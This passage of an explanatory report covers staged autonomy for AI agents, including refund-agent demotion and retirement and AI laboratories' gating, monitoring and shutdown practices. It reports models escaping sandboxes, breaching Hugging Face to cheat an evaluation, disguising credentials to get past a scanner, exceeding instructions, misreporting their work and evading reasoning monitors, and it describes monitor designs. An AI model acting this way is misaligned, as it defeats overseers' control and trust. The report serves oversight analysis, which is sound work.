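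*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt a reviewer's career. The second is hard to ensure when managers count completed cases, because an employee who stops to question a refund completes fewer of them. Amazon made a related point in October 2026, when it told its software engineers that measures such as the number of code changes and reviews are "deeply flawed", though it also said that these measures have tracked useful results fairly well so far (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

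Rotating reviewers has less support. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers makes it plausible that a fresh reviewer would catch more, but none of these experiments tested a break or a change of reviewer. Rotation is easy enough to try, and planted cases would show whether it helped.

Software limits remain the most reliable remedy because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Hossain and colleagues also tested the system behind their display as an automatic block. It tracks which files an agent built from which sources, and it reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Such software can block a file made from forbidden data, but cases like the broken kettle are worth an employee's four minutes because the software can't tell whether the kettle is broken.

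### Amazon's outages

Amazon reportedly responded to outages in 2025 and 2026 by adding human approval, although the company disputes much of the story.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. According to Financial Times reporting summarized in Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. This caused a 13-hour outage of a service for tracking cloud costs in parts of mainland China. Employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool had played a part in an earlier outage.

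Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the December event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

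Both accounts can be true. The agent may have chosen badly, and its permissions allowed it to act on that choice. Under Narasimha's scheme, software would have blocked an agent from deleting anything in production, no matter who had approved the deletion.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that shoppers on Amazon's retail website couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours in early March 2026, one of four serious incidents in a week. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* cites a Financial Times report that an internal briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly now need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes.

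Amazon denied this as well. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. By its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company told Fortune (2026) that it did not require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. But Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

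If the sign-off rule existed, it had the wrong trigger. In the one case that Amazon acknowledges, a person made the mistake after reading an AI tool's advice, and might not have labelled the change "AI-assisted". A rule based on consequences would require approval for any change that could stop customers from paying, whether a person or an agent had prepared it. The "controlled friction" in the internal documents is closer to such a rule.

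More review also requires more reviewers. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes an employee who told the Financial Times, "Our workload is increasing". Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more disruptions, and outsiders can't tell whether they did without knowing how many changes each engineer had to check.

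### Demotion

Demotion returns a system to a lower level of autonomy after an incident, a change or worsening results. To demote the refund agent, the payment service would set the agent's cap to zero, so the agent could draft refunds but not pay them.

Claude Code takes autonomy back after its automated checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The agent then returns to asking its user to approve each action. Reviewers of this kind caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, though a user who has just seen a run of blocks may be more alert.

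Narasimha describes a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent and passes the problem to a person. It trips when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, when the rules repeatedly block its requests, or when a change doesn't help with the fault that prompted it. Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. For example, an agent may keep restarting a service when the fault is in a database.

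The retailer should choose its thresholds before the agent starts paying, since in the week before Christmas everyone will have a reason to wait one more day. They might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds in a random daily sample of 30 | Two | The agent drafts and employees pay |
| Requests that the payment service refuses | Ten in an hour | Payments stop until an engineer has looked |
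| Failed attempts on one order | Three | An employee takes over that order |
| Planted cases that the reviewer approves | More than a third in a month | Employees decide referred cases before seeing the agent's proposal |

The last row concerns the person checking the agent, because the arrangement can become unsafe even when the agent's own work hasn't changed.

Checking 30 paid refunds at four minutes each takes two hours. How many wrong ones should trigger demotion depends on how the retailer weighs false alarms against delay. Suppose that the agent normally gets 1% of refunds wrong, which the finance director has accepted, and that a fault raises this to 10%:

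| Wrong refunds that trigger demotion | Chance of a false alarm on a normal day | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 96% |
| Two | 3.6% | 82% |
| Three | 0.3% | 59% |

A threshold of one would demote a healthy agent about every four days, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A threshold of two gives a false alarm roughly once a month and catches the fault within two days 97% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes occur independently, so the retailer still needs its daily limit.

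Software can demote the agent when it crosses a threshold, and either of the agent's owners can demote it at any time, without a meeting. Returning the agent to its former level should require a stage review, with new evidence that the fault is gone. A demotion can also be partial. If all the wrong refunds involve photos of damaged goods, only those cases need to go back to employees.

### Handing the work back

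When the agent loses its authority to pay, some of its work is half finished. The retailer could hand it over in this order:

1. The payment service sets the cap to zero and cancels every approval that the agent hasn't used yet.
2. An employee looks up each payment whose status is unknown, so that nobody pays it twice.
3. The team divides the waiting cases, oldest first, and tells customers about the delay.
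4. Someone rechecks the refunds that the agent has paid since the last clean sample, because the fault may have started before anyone noticed it.

Staff cuts become a problem at the third step. Paying 200 refunds a day by hand takes 13.3 hours, and the 100 referred cases take another 6.7, so the retailer needs 20 hours of work a day, or three people. If it kept only one reviewer after the agent took over, demoting the agent would leave most customers without an answer. Managers who know this will delay the demotion and end it early, whatever the threshold table requires.

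Hiring doesn't solve the problem in time, because a new employee won't know that the warehouse logs returns in the evening. The colleagues who did know may have left. Those who stayed may have gone a year without deciding a refund themselves, so they will be slower at first.

The retailer can prepare by training people in other departments to handle refunds and having them do so for one full day each month. That costs about $333 a month, the wages the agent saves in one day. It also gives the retailer recent human decisions to compare with the agent's. If this is too expensive, the finance director should accept in writing the delay customers would face after a demotion before approving the agent.

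### Retiring an agent

The retailer may retire an agent because it has a better one, no longer needs the work done or has had to demote the agent too often. Switching the agent off is not enough if its credentials still work, because another program could use them or someone could restart the agent.

Narasimha's emergency procedure is also a good checklist for a planned retirement. Staff revoke the agent's identity and its links to cloud accounts, shut down every running copy, block its network traffic and end its open sessions. One rehearsed command should do all of this. If every request must pass through the gateway, revoking the identity there and in the agent's accounts stops the agent from acting even if a copy keeps running.

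The retailer can revoke an agent's access without disrupting other work only if the agent has its own account. If the agent uses an employee's login, revoking access also locks out the employee. If several agents share an account, revoking it stops all of them, which gives staff a reason to put it off. The retailer should therefore give each agent a separate account from its first day.

The refund agent may also leave behind helpers with their own credentials, tasks scheduled for the next morning and standing permissions that its successor could inherit. Staff should remove these and then try a harmless order lookup with the old credentials to confirm that the order system refuses it. They should keep the logs, because a customer may dispute a refund months after the agent is shut down.

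## How AI laboratories stage access for new models

Before the retailer can buy a model for its refund agent, the laboratory that built the model has decided several times how much to let it do. Researchers trained it in a closed environment, then employees probably used it for their own work, and then customers got access. Each step gives the model access to more systems, much as raising the refund cap gives the agent access to more money.

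### Why staff use already widens autonomy

OpenAI's employees can connect an unreleased model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety rules. The same model had no live internet access during training. When staff start using it, before its public release, its authority grows a great deal although its capability stays the same.

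*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, notes that companies use their internal models for especially valuable work, such as AI research. It warns that a company could unknowingly give this research to a "scheming" model, one that pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A wrong refund costs the retailer $45, but if a model corrupted the safety tests for its successor, the damage could carry over into every later product.

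Staff now give agents more work than anyone can check step by step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of staff could use under monitoring. In one evaluation in the first half of 2026, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's rules told entrants to post publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and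 then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it, so the disclosure could not be undone.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential it was using and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable alone, which is a problem for any control that approves one action at a time.

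OpenAI paused staff access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems lenient for one case, in which the model issued a command to end every process it could on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of renewed use.

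None of the existing tests had caught these failures, so a laboratory can't fully settle beforehand whether staff should use a model. It also has to start with few users and be ready to withdraw their access.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's progress into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, just as the refund agent needs one before it is allowed to pay refunds.

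| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments without live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation before a major training run continues |
| Staff use | The internet, messages, code and internal systems | Trained behaviour, real-time monitoring and limits on access | Tests of the model's behaviour, and a review of whether the protections suit its new access |
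| Outside release | Customers' data and tools | The same, with refusals of dangerous requests and restricted access to some abilities | Tests for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, and the record of staff use |

During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet trust the model. It limits the model's privileges, uses virtual machines to isolate the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that the company finds weaknesses before a model in training does.

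Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitoring in layers. Probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A second model then examines the first model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that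 nobody predicted.

Once staff use the model, isolation offers much less protection, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence about that behaviour: fixed tests for known failures, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. Models increasingly recognize the fixed tests, which weakens them as evidence. In one study, models that often tried to guess what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore seem more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

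For outside release, OpenAI also measures dangerous capabilities against the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical", the top level, also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Under the November rules, the advisory group "may" review determinations at each stage, which leaves open how often it does. The group resembles the retailer's engineer, whom the finance director hears before deciding, while leadership is responsible for both the product's success and its risk.

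The retailer could copy one practice from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This record is close to an assumption register, but without a named owner or a scheduled check for each condition.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

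CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this to cheat on an evaluation. The models were still at the research stage, where isolation was supposed to contain them whatever they tried to do. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone.

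OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let individual workloads resume after assessing them. On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

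On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed until their runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

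The rebuilt isolation failed again on September 20, when a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An unnoticed open connection had also compromised Anthropic's evaluations, but monitoring detected the September 20 breach while the run was still going.

That autumn, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization and on telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A customer might well have preferred it in a short trial, because a model that pushes through obstacles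 gets more done as long as none of those obstacles is a rule it should follow.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures for its monitoring and shutdown:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Target for alerting staff once the system has surfaced a concern |
| 30 minutes | Time staff have to show that a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the work |
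| 35 seconds | Maximum time from a decision to stop a job to the end of the model's output |
| 15 minutes | Time within which monitoring flagged the September breach, with a person reviewing it three minutes later |
| 20% | Estimated extra computing for the work under monitoring |

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central shutdown system connected to every research workload that runs a model. If that system fails, the models stop. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to write their own off-switch or remember to include one.

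Shutting down takes much less time than deciding to do so. Under the two 30-minute limits, an hour could pass between a first warning and a pause. The long-running model took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, and an agent that acted every ten seconds would take 360 actions in an hour. The September response was much faster than the limits require, but it was only one incident.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity with its new monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. But OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is a weaker test than an attack its designers had never seen.

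The extra 20% for monitoring would add about $200,000 to a workload that used $1 million of computing, which matters to a laboratory short of computing power.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies are the natural ones to compare with OpenAI's.

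| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | Stage rules of November 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The company, while a separate trust can call for outside review | An internal governance body |
| Internal use | A separate stage with a review before it | No separate section in the policy | A safety case review for large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities |
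| What it publishes | Its frameworks, system cards and incident accounts | Its policy and roadmap, a system card with each release, and periodic risk reports | Its framework |

Anthropic has changed its approach the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. After later revisions, Anthropic adopted a substantially different policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new design depends on flexibility.

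The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap of its own safety goals and a series of risk reports. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do and how well its safeguards and security work. It publishes system cards, which describe a model's tested abilities and risks, only when it releases a model. The public would therefore learn about a model that only staff use mainly through the risk reports, and such a model could do months of work before the next report appears.

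Anthropic has also given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic's record of changes, since April 2026 the trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but the change doesn't give it a veto over a model. The approval requirement stops management from picking a friendly reviewer. OpenAI's published rules don't prevent this.

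Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before any outside launch. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities, because their use inside the company could also be dangerous. This trigger for internal review is narrower than OpenAI's. A model with strong hacking skills but modest AI research skills would need a safety case before an outside launch, though this rule would not require one before staff used it widely.

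According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve the safety case before broad deployment, and the company acknowledges that it is still developing some of its monitoring tools. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the stronger security standard in the latest version of the framework but calls its new governance section thin and finds little outside accountability.

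On paper, OpenAI's rules are the most direct of the three in dealing with staff use. They are also the newest, and OpenAI introduced them only in response to a breach of another company.

### Outside researchers inside OpenAI

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and published the results in October. According to CNA, they estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

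The review gave outsiders a kind of evidence that no published framework contains. Everyone who read OpenAI's written rules could have followed them perfectly while some of the traffic went unmonitored.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors", whose work thezvi describes in detail:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
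| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | One run, with a broader look at monitoring agreed only in outline |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

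On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees (reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

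An employee who thinks a test was badly designed is therefore unlikely to mention it casually to an assessor. Reviewers learn which questions to ask from such conversations. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are hardly neutral, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and know what outside reviewers need.

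OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting formal statements about what they have learned informally. Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

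These terms are enough for Apollo to publish unfavourable findings about the models, but they are less suited to uncovering problems within the company. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. A reviewer could conclude that a model was well tested without learning whether anyone had overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

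### What the law and the White House require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main American law that covers laboratories' internal use of their models. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of that catastrophic risk.

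OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in response to the law. For the risk that a model circumvents oversight, the framework covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", those deployed internally. This is narrower than the law's wording, which gives evasion of oversight as one example of an internal risk. It is also narrower than OpenAI's November rules, which require a review of every model before staff use it. The framework also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework for the EU's Code of Practice.

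SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but largely lets it choose the thresholds. It is harder to catch a laboratory breaking a vague framework than a precise one, so every laboratory's lawyers have a reason to prefer words like "may" and "in some cases".

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations yet, but if the case goes to trial, the state may obtain internal records that none of the embedded assessors can see.

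The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start before the standards they are auditing against are settled, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

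OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of its commitments under the accord. Unlike these assessors, an auditor usually checks whether the company did what it said it would do. If the new auditors do that, they could fill the gap the four assessors leave.

### Can a laboratory judge its own gates?

The obvious objection to all three frameworks is that the company that wants to release a model also writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the model passed. The equivalent at the retailer would be letting the head of customer service set the refund cap, count the errors and sign the approval. A laboratory has much more at stake, because delaying a model can cost it revenue and let a competitor get ahead.

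Recent events give the objection some force. Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained its pause commitment. While cutting costs elsewhere, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...* relays an Axios report that employees feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety.

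Yet some gates have halted a model's development or release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, before any customer could be harmed and though no law required it to. It paused work on the first Astra because of what the model might be capable of. These decisions are better evidence for gates than the pause after the September breach, since almost any company would stop after a model escaped. They also delayed research and left OpenAI with a finished model that earned nothing from the public.

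OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in mid-November and makes the GPT-6.1 decision harder to interpret. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

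One of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was that it misreported its work. GPT-6.2 may have improved greatly on GPT-6.1 while still falling slightly short of GPT-6, in which case the release check worked. Or OpenAI may have relaxed the standard after going long enough without a new flagship. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the published comparison, because it compares GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6 and leaves out GPT-6.1. They could have told if OpenAI had published a pass mark before the tests, like the one the retailer's finance director sets for refunds.

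Outsiders also see only the refusals that a company chooses to announce. To judge how strict a release review is, they would need to know how many models were reviewed, how many passed, and how often leadership overruled its advisers. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results are used in release decisions, which could provide some of this information.

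Even a strict release standard doesn't restrict how staff use a model. A model that isn't good enough for customers may still be working inside the company, with access to the code and tests for the next model. Anthropic said in its reply to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A laboratory under pressure could meet a demanding release standard by releasing less and using more of its models in-house, and the public would see only cautious release decisions.
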